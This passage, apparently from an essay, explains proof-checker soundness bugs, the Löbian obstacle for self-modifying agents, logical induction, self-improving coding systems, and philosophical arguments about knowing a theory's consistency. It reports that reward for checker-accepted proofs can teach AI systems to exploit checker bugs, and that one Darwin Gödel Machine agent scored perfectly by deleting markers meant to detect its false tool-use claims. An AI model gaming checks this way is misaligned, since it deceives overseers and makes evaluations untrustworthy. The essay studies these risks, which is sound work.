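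Lean4Lean would not have caught this bug, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's code and had the same bug. Carneiro has not verified that part of Lean4Lean. A finished verification should have exposed the problem, since nobody can prove that a checker follows the rules if it skips a necessary check.

It is less clear that verification would have caught the faulty equality checks. Lean's algorithm for comparing two expressions never reports unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored successful comparisons and combined them. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it would accept that a equals c, even if it would have rejected this earlier. The new answer was correct, so the bug did not violate the property that Carneiro proves about comparisons, and verifying only the comparison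 function would have found no error. The contradiction came from the code for inductive types, which gave inconsistent results when the answers changed partway through.

The memory bug came from the runtime system that runs compiled Lean programs, not from the logic or the kernel's algorithms. Lean4Lean is also a compiled Lean program, so it depends on this runtime, which a proof about Lean4Lean's source code does not cover. The theorems about Candle and Milawa do cover the systems that run those provers.

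Independent checkers have a better record on these bugs, but nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited the faulty test for propositions. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have that bug. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of test cases for Lean checkers, includes another proof of False that nanoda once accepted. Using both nanoda and Lean4Lean would protect against more bugs than using either alone. But one proof can exploit different bugs in different checkers, as in the Collatz case, so each additional checker helps less than it would if their failures were independent.

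Other provers have had such problems too. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, and the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now produce proofs too long for anyone to read in full, so the kernel's check is often the only complete one. This weakens Harrison's first reply from 2006, that an undiscovered bug was unlikely to turn up by chance in one particular proof. Training that rewards a system for every proof the checker accepts also rewards it for exploiting a bug in the checker, so the system can learn to do this even if nobody intends it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends that developers use the strictest available checks when they train models on proofs.

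Many failures do not involve the kernel. *NanoProof* (2026) describes how the Lean REPL, a tool that lets other programs send proof steps to Lean, used to accept incorrect proofs because it skipped the kernel's check of some steps. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a bug in a Lean function for cutting up strings. The company then produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct, although the kernel was not at fault.

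Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, has set out criteria for major machine-checked proofs. According to *ProofVMM* (2026), they include a clean build, a check by an independent kernel, and confirmation that the theorem in the file matches a trusted statement of the result. The last is necessary because a kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

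A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge produced the proof with Anthropic's Claude and released its Lean files on 20 November 2026. J. L. Nielsen objected that some definitions in the files were trivially true, and *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examined this objection in an independent audit. A trivial definition generally does no harm if it appears only in intermediate steps, because the kernel checks what follows from the definition as written. It matters if the final theorem's meaning depends on it, since the theorem may then state something much weaker than the original conjecture.

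How much a reader has to assume about Lean's logic depends on the theorem. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) points out that consistency is enough for a Π1 theorem, while other theorems generally need soundness. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so consistency is enough to trust a proof of it. The Collatz conjecture, in its usual form, is a Π2 sentence because it says that for every starting number, there is a number of steps after which the sequence reaches 1. If Lean's theory were consistent but unsound, even a flawless kernel could certify a proof of the conjecture when it is false, or a disproof when it is true.

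## Machine reasoners that must trust themselves or their successors

Milawa can replace its checker because the old checker first verifies that the new one accepts only sentences with elementary proofs. Milawa never has to show that those sentences are true. A machine that acts on its theorems needs to know that another machine's theorems are true before handing its work over, and Löb's theorem makes this hard to establish. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a paper they developed at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents very like itself, which approve others in turn, as in a pattern of identical tiles.

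They used proofs instead of tests because small risks add up. If each of 1,000 self-modifications had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent. Proofs from true axioms add no such risk at each step.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a machine controls a valve and has to keep the pressure in a tank below a limit. A known program computes the pressure from the valve setting, so "setting b is safe" is a sentence of arithmetic. The machine works in a theory T and uses a setting only after proving in T that it is safe. Its designers now offer it a faster successor that works in T and follows the same rule. The machine may install the successor only if it can prove that this is safe too. It can try to argue as follows:

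1. The successor uses a setting b only if it has a proof in T that b is safe.
2. So for any b that the successor uses, T proves that b is safe.
3. So b is safe.

Step 3 relies on the principle "if T proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves this setting is safe, then it is safe" only if T already proves that the setting is safe. Suppose setting 9 would burst the tank, and T proves this. To approve the successor, the machine has to show that T does not also prove setting 9 safe, which would amount to proving T consistent.

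The machine could instead check each of the successor's proofs line by line, but then the successor would save it little work. It also can't list the successor's choices in advance, because a machine that could do this would have little need for a successor. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, uses the term Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for the general problem of reasoning about a more capable agent without being able to predict what it will do.

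The obstacle also arises outside formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and philosophers use to model agents, become inconsistent when they include self-referential sentences. It offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

### Each generation with a weaker theory

The simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be PA plus one axiom for each property, stating that if PA proves a number has the property, then it does. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same kind of axioms about T₁. If PA is sound, so are both extensions.

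1. The first machine works in T₂, and its successor will work in T₁. The successor uses only settings that T₁ proves safe, and T₂ has an axiom stating that such settings are safe. So the first machine approves the successor.
2. The second machine works in T₁ and approves a third that works in PA, by the same argument.
3. The third machine works in PA, which has no such axioms about its own theorems. It cannot approve a fourth machine that works in PA.

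The third machine could approve a successor that works in a finite part of PA, since PA can prove that the theorems of each finite part are true. But that successor would be weaker still.

Designers who want 100 handovers can start with T₁₀₀, but they have to choose the number in advance. Each machine also proves less than the one before it, even though each new version was supposed to be an improvement. For example, the second machine can prove that PA is consistent, but the third cannot.

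Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two endless sequences of agents. In both, each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent falls below a fixed level of strength. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, calls these constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable.

### Weaver's assertible sentences

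Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, wanted all the machines to use the same theory. He begins with a simple repair, changing the rule for acting so that a machine accepts "T proves that b is safe" as permission to use b, just as it accepts "b is safe". The machine can then act on an assistant's report that a proof exists without checking the proof. It can also act when it has a short proof that a proof exists but the proof itself would be too long to write out.

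This repair does not cover every case. The machine may need to prove that every setting is safe but be able to prove only that, for each setting n, T proves n safe. PA is in the same position with Artemov's series of consistency claims. The machine might also prove "b is safe, or T proves that b is safe" without proving either half. Either half alone would permit it to act, but the combined sentence does not.

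To close these gaps, Weaver adds to PA the predicate "A is assertible", intended to mean that there is a perfect justification for asserting A. For example, if every case of a general statement is assertible, then so is the general statement. The theory can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no axiom for the reverse inference. It also does not assume the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain the new predicate. A final axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible.

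The theory proves, as one general statement, that all its theorems are assertible. The proof goes through a derivation line by line. The axioms are assertible, including the final one, because the theory may infer that anything it has asserted is assertible. Applying modus ponens to assertible sentences yields only assertible sentences. The theory also proves that its consistency is assertible.

This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because the theory cannot in general infer that a sentence is true from its being assertible. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". The theory refutes L, because L implies both that L is assertible and that it is not. If the theory also had the axiom "if L is assertible, then L", it could infer from its refutation of L that L is not assertible. That is equivalent to L, so the theory would be inconsistent.

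Weaver then gives the machine a rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". This covers all the cases that the first repair missed. For instance, if T proves each setting safe, then each setting is assertibly safe. It is therefore assertible that all of them are safe, and the machine may act.

The rule is safe if the axioms of the original theory are true, because Weaver proves that the extended theory then never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. The rule can fail if the original theory is only consistent. For example, let U be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. U is consistent, but extending it gives a theory that proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence is then assertible, so the machine has permission to do anything.

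Weaver's axioms allow this, because they all remain true if every sentence counts as assertible, including 0 = 1. The statement "all my theorems are assertible" therefore rules nothing out by itself. The reason to trust the machine is Weaver's separate theorem, which applies only if the original axioms are true.

A successor that takes its own actions is a harder case, because the first machine has to approve all its future decisions at once. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the successor prove theorems but not act on them. He also constructs an endless chain of machines that do act. The first may act if it proves that the action makes success assertible to degree κ₁, meaning that "it is assertible that" appears κ₁ times before "the goal will be achieved". Its successor must reach degree κ₂, the next κ₃, and so on. Each degree is one lower than the last, because reasoning about a successor's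 proof adds one "it is assertible that".

All the machines in this chain use the same theory, so none loses strength. But the degrees cannot be ordinary natural numbers, because no sequence of those goes down by one forever. The axioms about the degrees are consistent, since we can satisfy any finite number of these axioms by starting with a large enough degree. Weaver assumes that his earlier theorems also hold for this theory. That is a substantial assumption, because his safety theorem requires true axioms, and no ordinary natural numbers satisfy all the axioms about the degrees.

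### Reflection in a working proof assistant

Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a form of reflection in HOL4. Their 2015 tool lets a user who has shown that HOL proves A conclude that A is true. Like Harrison's consistency proof for HOL Light, it needs an added assumption that some type is large enough to contain a model of HOL. They extended the method to systems that replace themselves, using an endless series of ever larger sets. This requires assumptions that HOL, if consistent, cannot prove.

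Another approach restricts the agent's environment. Fallenstein and Soares had earlier shown that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) shows that these facts hold for environments described by causal graphs with a particular structure.

All this work assumes that a machine would rely on proofs. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic. A proof about the outside world also depends on assumptions about how probable different environments are, so he thinks it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Yudkowsky conceded that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defended it by analogy with chess, where someone who can't say how to play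 perfectly with unlimited computing power doesn't understand the game well enough to program an ordinary chess computer. This is a reasonable defence of studying the problem, but it does not show that a solution for provers would carry over to machines that learn from data.

### A market in mathematical sentences

A reasoner that uses probabilities might avoid the obstacle, since it does not need to be certain that its successor is right. But ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, so every theorem must be as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, even before anyone has proved it.

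*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with one that a computer can meet. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence A pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70 percent. Each day the market sets new prices, and a separate program adds theorems of some theory, such as PA, to a growing list.

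Traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices, each following a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means compatible with the theorems listed so far. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit, and Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version of the work, states the result for any process that lists theorems in this way.

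### What the market says about consistency

Let f be any computable function, such as f(n) = a tower of n twos. If PA is consistent, the price on day n of the sentence "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1 as n grows.

This is because a trader could buy a share whenever the day's sentence costs less than 95 cents. PA can prove each of these sentences by checking all the possible proofs, so every share eventually pays $1 and earns the trader more than 5 cents. If the price were below 95 cents on infinitely many days, the trader could keep its risk bounded by limiting how many shares it held at once, and still make unlimited profits. The same argument works for any other price below $1.

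The logical inductor assigns these probabilities long before anyone could finish the check. It does the same for any other consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list, even one stronger than PA. If Pudlák's conjecture is correct, PA has no polynomial-length proofs that PA + Con(PA) is free of short contradictions. A logical inductor over PA still comes to assign these statements high probability, because it can do so without first finding proofs.

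The price of Con(PA) itself, by contrast, has a limit strictly between $0 and $1, assuming that PA is sound and so neither proves nor refutes Con(PA). Suppose the price fell towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price reached 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It could never lose more than its dollar. But no theorem on the list would ever refute Con(PA), so the shares might all pay out, and the possible profit would be unbounded. The price therefore cannot approach zero. The same argument about ¬Con(PA) shows that the price of Con(PA) cannot approach $1 either.

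The theorem does not determine where between 0 and 1 the limit lies. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ and at most 1 − C × 2⁻ᵏ, where C is a positive constant and k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. If k is a few hundred, these bounds exclude almost nothing, and the final price could be either 1 cent or 99 cents.

Confidence in every bounded statement does not imply confidence in Con(PA). A trader who buys a bounded statement for less than $1 is sure of a profit, because PA eventually proves it. But PA never settles Con(PA), so shares in it might turn out to be worthless, and a trader who kept buying them until the price approached $1 would risk unlimited losses.

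If PA is consistent, so is the theory U, and for large n a logical inductor over U is almost certain on day n that no proof of a contradiction in U has f(n) or fewer symbols. But U also proves the false sentence ¬Con(U), so the probability the inductor assigns to U being inconsistent approaches 1. It therefore comes to expect on day n that U has a contradiction, but only one whose proof is longer than f(n) symbols.

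Logical induction is compatible with Gödel's theorem because the theorem limits what a theory can prove, and a logical inductor can give a sentence a high price without a proof. In the limit, the price of a sentence is $1, which represents certainty, exactly when the theory proves it. A logical inductor over PA therefore cannot become certain of Con(PA), since PA cannot prove it. It can still become confident in a sentence without being certain, often well before any proof is found. We can force the price of Con(PA) to $1 by making all prices conditional on it, but this produces a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA), which is uncertain whether that larger theory is consistent.

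### Trusting tomorrow's prices

Logical inductors also come to trust their own later probabilities. An inductor's current probability for a sentence A is at least about 90 percent, conditional on the assumption that it will assign A a probability above 90 percent on a given later day. This is the probabilistic counterpart of "if I prove it, it is true", and the theorem covers sentences that the inductor has not yet settled.

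Self-referential sentences show why no contradiction results. Let A be the sentence "today's price of A is below 50 cents". Traders profit by buying A if its price is clearly below 50 cents, since A is then true, and by selling it if the price is clearly above, since A is then false. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the price therefore approaches 50 cents, and whether a given sentence is true depends on a difference too small for traders to exploit. The self-trust theorem likewise replaces the sharp threshold of 90 cents with a slightly blurred one, because a sharp threshold would reintroduce the paradoxes.

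The guarantee applies only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we can "completely ruin" a logical inductor's prices on the 23rd day, for example by setting them all to zero, and the whole sequence will still count as a logical inductor. The definition therefore does not guarantee good prices on any given day, but a machine has to decide on a given day whether to install its successor. The theorem also concerns only later prices of the same inductor, so it does not establish that a successor with a different algorithm deserves the same trust.

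The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and the paper calls it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Each day it must simulate a growing list of traders and find prices by brute-force search. To limit the traders' losses, it checks their holdings against every combination of truth values that the known theorems allow. With only 100 undecided sentences, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The market must do much more computation than the traders trying to exploit it, and the paper proves no useful bounds on how soon the prices become reliable.

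A logical inductor also does not choose actions. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how an agent that acts on probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. One difficulty is that a high probability may fall as a reasoner learns more, whereas a proof remains valid. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, and cites Stuart Armstrong's argument that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners. Demski aims to find out which properties of an agent would persist, so that an AI system would have no motive to remove its own safeguards.

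### Rewriting after a proof

Ten years before the tiling paper, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a self-modifying program that contains a proof searcher and axioms about its hardware, its own code and the utility it is supposed to maximize. The program can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, as soon as it proves that making the change now is better than continuing to search for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is "globally optimal".

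That conclusion depends on what the axioms can prove. If the new code will make further changes based on its own proofs, the old code must prove that those changes will be useful too, which brings back the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky also considered Schmidhuber's criterion for switching to the new code "underspecified".

A machine that changes itself only when it has proof that the change is an improvement will also reject good changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simple score, where a program gets 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Any fixed proof-checking procedure that accepts only real improvements in this score must miss infinitely many of them.

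Gödel's theorem gives an example. Suppose the current program searches for a contradiction in T and outputs 1 if it finds one, and the proposed replacement outputs 1 immediately. If T is consistent, the current program scores 0 and the replacement is an improvement. But proving this in T would require proving T's consistency in T, which the theorem rules out. A machine that accepts only proofs in T will therefore keep the worse program forever.

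### Rewriting after a test

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement of proof. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents that use language models to write software. In each round, it has some of these agents modify their own code, then tests the new versions on programming tasks. It adds working versions to the archive and discards the rest. Because the archive keeps many versions, a mediocre agent can still have good descendants. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

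The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests of its successors rather than proofs about them, so it does not face the Löbian obstacle. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims.

Moser and colleagues prove that if there are no limits on what programs may do, no automatic test can perfectly tell whether a new program improves on the current one. Suppose a test always gives an answer, and the new program runs that test on itself, then outputs 0 if accepted and 1 if rejected. If the current program scores 0, the test has either accepted a program that is no improvement or rejected one that is. Letting the test make random choices does not help, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time. The theorem does not cover tests that consult a human.

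Time limits avoid this problem. If a program scores only when it outputs 1 within, say, a million steps, a computer can test any finite list of candidates perfectly. A program that tried to run the whole test on itself would run out of time. But the test then measures only the time-limited score, which may not be what the designers care about.

Moser and colleagues show that a program's measured score can rise while its actual ability falls. In their example, a program solves 20 tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and stop solving another. After ten updates, the measured score has risen to 10, while the number of tasks the program can actually solve has fallen to 10. Every update met the test's standard, and the example involves no attempt to cheat. The damage comes from many small changes, much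 as in Yudkowsky's argument about risks that add up.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed procedures to maintain its archive and choose parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, not just its own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a newer system, Hyperagents, can also edit its own improvement procedure. A fault in that procedure could affect every later version. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss in their example, but they leave open how fast such losses can grow if a system adapts to the testing schedule.

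## Whether a system's proof of its own consistency gives it knowledge

The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests can at least reject a bad program. A theory's proof of its own consistency is useless as a test, because every inconsistent theory would pass. Many philosophers conclude that such a proof would be worthless even if Gödel's theorem allowed it. The full argument goes like this:

1. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one stating that it is consistent.
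2. A proof of this kind therefore does not, on its own, distinguish a consistent theory from an inconsistent one.
3. So it gives no reassurance to someone who doubts that the theory is consistent.
4. So someone who relies on the theory does not know that it is consistent.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the argument up to step 3, which is correct as long as we keep the words "on its own". A proof can also contain an explanation, as Pakhomov's derivation does. But a reader who finds that derivation convincing is relying on its modest axioms about sets, not on the fact that the theory proves a sentence about itself.

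Step 4 does not follow from step 3. People know many things that they could not prove to a determined doubter. Most of us know what we had for breakfast, even though we could not convince someone who distrusts all memories by appealing to more memories. Horsten's *On Reflection* (2021) quotes the philosopher Tyler Burge, who thinks we know that arithmetic is consistent but that "no proof of it adds significantly to the ground for our belief". If Burge is right, the user of a theory may well know that it is consistent, but that knowledge has to come from something other than the theory's proof of its own consistency.

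### What Hilbert wanted from a weaker theory

Hilbert wanted to prove that the mathematics of infinite sets was consistent by using only finite reasoning about strings of symbols, which he regarded as completely secure. Such a proof could have persuaded someone who doubted infinite sets, because it would not have used them. Gödel's theorem blocks this plan if the theory of infinite sets includes the finite methods, since a theory that cannot prove its own consistency has no part that can prove it either. The theorem therefore matters even though a theory's proof of its own consistency would give a doubter no reason to trust the theory.

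The philosopher Evert Beth and the mathematician Paul Cohen drew the more sweeping conclusion that a consistency proof always needs less elementary or more powerful methods than the theory itself. Detlefsen (1979), in *On Interpreting Gödel's Second Theorem*, takes them to mean that the proof's premises are always more doubtful than the theory's axioms, and argues that this is false. If all the axioms of PA are true, then PA is consistent, so Con(PA) cannot be more doubtful than the axioms taken together. Someone who adopts Con(PA) as a premise can prove in one line that PA is consistent, and takes no greater risk than PA's users already do. The proof is useless to someone who doubts that PA is consistent, but not because its premise is especially doubtful.

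Michael Resnik argued more narrowly in 1974 that a consistency proof for a theory will teach us nothing if the theory is as strong as any we are willing to take seriously. Detlefsen replied that there may be no such theory, because anyone who takes a theory T seriously should be equally willing to take T + Con(T) seriously. This is probably true, but it does not refute Resnik's main point, since T + Con(T) proves that T is consistent only by assuming it.

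Gentzen's consistency proof for PA is a better example of a proof that might teach us something. As Waxman explains in *Did Gentzen Prove the Consistency of Arithmetic?*, Gentzen assigned each derivation in PA an ordinal below ε₀ and gave a procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating the procedure would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals. Induction up to ε₀ rules out such a sequence, so PA is consistent. The rest of the proof needs only primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory much weaker than PA.

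Alfred Tarski reportedly joked that Gentzen's proof had increased his confidence in arithmetic "by an epsilon", which in calculus is an arbitrarily small amount. The worry is that anyone who doubts induction on the ordinary numbers should also doubt induction on a longer series that includes them. Waxman replies that PA allows induction for any property its language can express, while Gentzen needed it only for properties that can be written without the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". Someone might reasonably doubt induction for very complex properties and still accept Gentzen's kind, which uses a longer series but simpler properties. The proof is informative for that person, though Waxman thinks it falls short of the "real vindication" that Gentzen claimed.

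Detlefsen proposed another way to save Hilbert's program, by adding a rule to finitary reasoning. If a procedure shows, for each number separately, that it has a property, the rule lets us infer that every number has it. For each number n, we can calculate that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, so the rule yields Con(PA). But the calculation gives this result for every n only if PA is consistent, so we must already know Con(PA) to know that the rule applies.

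### The fuel gauge that checks itself

Philosophers have studied the same kind of circle outside mathematics. In an example from Jonathan Vogel, a driver sees that the fuel gauge reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and then infers that the gauge was right this time. By doing this every day, the driver could build a perfect record for the gauge without ever checking the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly everyone agrees that something is wrong with it. Waxman's diagnosis is that a deduction gives us no new justification for its conclusion if we needed that justification to accept one of the premises.

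A theorem prover could do the same thing. After proving each theorem A, it could infer that A is true and record that its proof led to a true conclusion. After a thousand theorems it would have recorded a thousand successes, but so would a prover that had 0 = 1 as an axiom. The record is evidence of the prover's reliability only if the check could have exposed an error. For example, the prover could prove that two expressions are equal and then compute both values with a separate program.

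What a reasoner should do instead is harder to say. In 2002 the philosopher Stewart Cohen described a dilemma that he called the problem of "easy knowledge". If a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable, then bootstrapping seems to let us learn that it is reliable without an independent check. But if we must know that a source is reliable before we use it, we can never start, because every check uses some source. A prover could not require a proof of its theory's consistency before accepting any theorem, because that proof would be a theorem too.

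Crispin Wright's solution is that we may rely on some assumptions without evidence for them. He says we have this entitlement when we have no sufficient reason to think the assumption false, and any attempt to justify it would rest on further assumptions that are no more secure. Horsten argues that the consistency of PA meets both conditions for someone whose mathematics consists of PA. But according to Wright, entitlement allows us only to trust such an assumption, not to believe it.

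### Is Willard's axiom knowledge, trust or habit?

Willard's theory IS_D(PA) has an axiom stating that it is consistent, so it can "prove" its consistency in one line. As Waxman points out, deriving an axiom from itself provides no support for it. PA plus S has the same kind of axiom, but its axiom is false. If two machines each used one of these theories, both would report that they were consistent, and we could not tell from the reports which one to believe.

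The reason to trust the first machine is Willard's separate consistency theorem, which is convincing only to people who already believe PA's Π1 theorems. Their reasons for believing PA do not depend on IS_D(PA), so the argument is not circular, but it requires a belief about PA that PA cannot prove.

Willard wrote in 2020 that theories like his offer "some type of partial knowledge" of their own consistency. Whether a machine using such a theory has this knowledge depends on what knowledge requires. On one common view, a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable source, even if the believer cannot explain why the source is reliable. In this sense, a machine could know that its theory was consistent if its engineers had proved the axiom safe before installing it. Its knowledge would then depend on the engineers' work, much as a child can know the date of a battle because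 a teacher looked it up. If careless engineers installed the same axiom without a proof, the machine would be just as confident but would not know that its theory was consistent, even if the axiom happened to be true.

On a stricter view, knowledge requires reasons that the knower can give, and the machine has no good ones. It can cite the axiom, and it can prove that PA is consistent, but that proof depends on other axioms of IS_D(PA), which assume that PA's Π1 theorems are true.

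We might also deny that the machine believes anything about its consistency, which seems the most natural view of a simple prover. In practice the axiom lets it stop looking for a proof of ¬A once it has proved A, and a programmer could get the same behaviour with a simple instruction. We would have more reason to attribute the belief to a machine that used the axiom in long arguments about its own future theorems.

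Wright's notion of entitlement fits the axiom fairly well, but it also fits some false axioms. Before anyone had derived a contradiction from PA plus S, a reasoner might have had no particular reason to doubt S and no more secure way to justify it. The reasoner would then have been entitled to trust S until somebody found the contradiction. Since a reasoner can be entitled to trust a false axiom, entitlement is not enough for knowledge, which requires the axiom to be true.

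### Does accepting a theory commit you to its consistency?

People who accept PA rarely treat its consistency as an open question. According to what the philosopher Walter Dean calls the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is also committed to further statements that the axioms do not imply, such as the statement that the theory is consistent. Horsten defends a weaker claim, that people can come to know that their theory is consistent by thinking about what they already accept. He imagines a mathematician who accepts all of PA and has never wondered whether it is consistent. This mathematician can get there in three stages:

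1. She notices that she accepts every induction axiom because of its form, whatever property it is about. She concludes that she is disposed to believe everything PA proves.
2. She realizes that if she ever derived a contradiction in PA, she would have to give up some of its axioms. She can now become more cautious about PA or, if she still accepts it without reservation, form the belief that it is consistent.
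3. She works out how to code proofs as numbers and recognizes that Con(PA) expresses her new belief.

She never justifies the claim that PA is consistent. Horsten argues that she is still entitled to believe it, whereas Wright thinks she is entitled only to trust it. If she knew PA's axioms to begin with, she now knows Con(PA) as well.

Horsten accepts that the method can only pass on whatever support the starting theory had. Cezary Cieśliński suggested the example of someone who believes everything a guru says. This person might notice his reliance on the guru and come to believe that the guru is reliable, but he would not be entitled to that belief because he never had a good reason to listen to the guru. Even with a respectable theory, the second stage can reduce someone's confidence in it. Horsten knows mathematicians who are not confident that standard set theory will never produce a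 contradiction, and he thinks it is reasonable for them to accept the theory a little less firmly.

The "self-hating" theory U, which is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, is an awkward case for the thesis because adding the statement that U is consistent produces a contradiction. It makes more sense to treat this as a flaw in U than as a counterexample to the thesis. Someone who fully accepted U would have to accept all of PA's axioms and also believe that they lead to a contradiction, which is irrational even though U is consistent.

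Dean's own objection is that some views of mathematics, which he calls epistemically stable, justify one theory and nothing stronger. One example is finitism. On William Tait's analysis, finitists accept exactly the methods of PRA. They can see that each method is sound, but they lack the general concept of a function needed to survey them all, so they cannot complete the first of Horsten's stages. Horsten agrees that stopping at PRA is not irrational. He therefore rejects the stronger thesis, suggested by the logician Solomon Feferman, that anyone who accepts a theory *ought* to accept its reflection principles.

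Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, argues for a firmer conclusion that applies to fewer theories. Brauer calls a statement mathematically certain if we have no mathematical grounds for doubting it, and argues that if all of a theory's axioms are certain, then so is its reflection principle, "if the theory proves A, then A". If we had grounds for doubting the principle, it would have to be plausible that the theory proves a false A. But then at least one of the axioms would be false, and we have no grounds for thinking so.

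It follows that no one can be certain that a list of axioms that a computer could write out captures everything that is mathematically certain. If someone were, the list's consistency would also be certain, but by Gödel's theorem its consistency does not follow from the list.

Brauer gives Robinson arithmetic (Q) as an example of a theory that is certain, and its seven axioms are very hard to doubt. The argument is less reassuring for stronger theories, because grounds for doubt can turn up later. Gottlob Frege thought he had based arithmetic on laws of logic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

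Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment*, take a more formal approach based on two principles. The first is that rewriting a theory's axioms in a form we can easily show to be equivalent does not change its users' commitments. The second is roughly that someone who can see that F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on are all axioms is committed to "every x has F".

Together these principles commit PA's users to Con(PA). For each pair of numbers m and n, PA proves "if m codes a proof of F(n), then F(n)". We can easily show that PA proves all these sentences, so adding them as axioms does not change anyone's commitments. By the second principle, PA's users are then committed to the general statement that whenever PA proves F(n), F(n) is true. If F(n) is the sentence 0 = 1 for every n, this statement is Con(PA). According to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), general statements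 of this kind are the least that the two principles commit anyone to.

The argument depends mainly on the second principle, which allows the step from every instance to the general statement. PA lacks this step for Artemov's series of consistency claims. Most people who accept PA would take it without hesitation, but a sceptic could refuse, and nothing in PA would show that the sceptic was wrong.

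### Adding consistency from outside

A reasoner who goes through Horsten's stages ends up with PA + Con(PA), and can then repeat them with this larger theory. Turing studied such sequences of theories in 1939. PA^ω combines all the theories reached in finitely many repetitions, and the sequence then continues with PA^ω + Con(PA^ω). The encyclopedia entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* comments that "we shall never catch up with Gödel", since however far the sequence goes, no theory in it proves its own consistency.

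Turing also found that for every true Π1 sentence, some sequence of this kind proves it at the first stage after PA^ω. This sounds like a way to settle a great many open problems, but it depends on a trick with the description of the axioms. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We can write a rule for listing the axioms of a theory:

- Check the even numbers in order. After each success, add the axioms of the next finite stage.
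- If a counterexample turns up, add the axiom that the theory with these rules is consistent.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the rule lists exactly the axioms of PA^ω. If the conjecture has a counterexample, the theory includes a statement of its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. PA can prove this second conditional. The next stage adds the statement that the theory is consistent, so it proves the conjecture.

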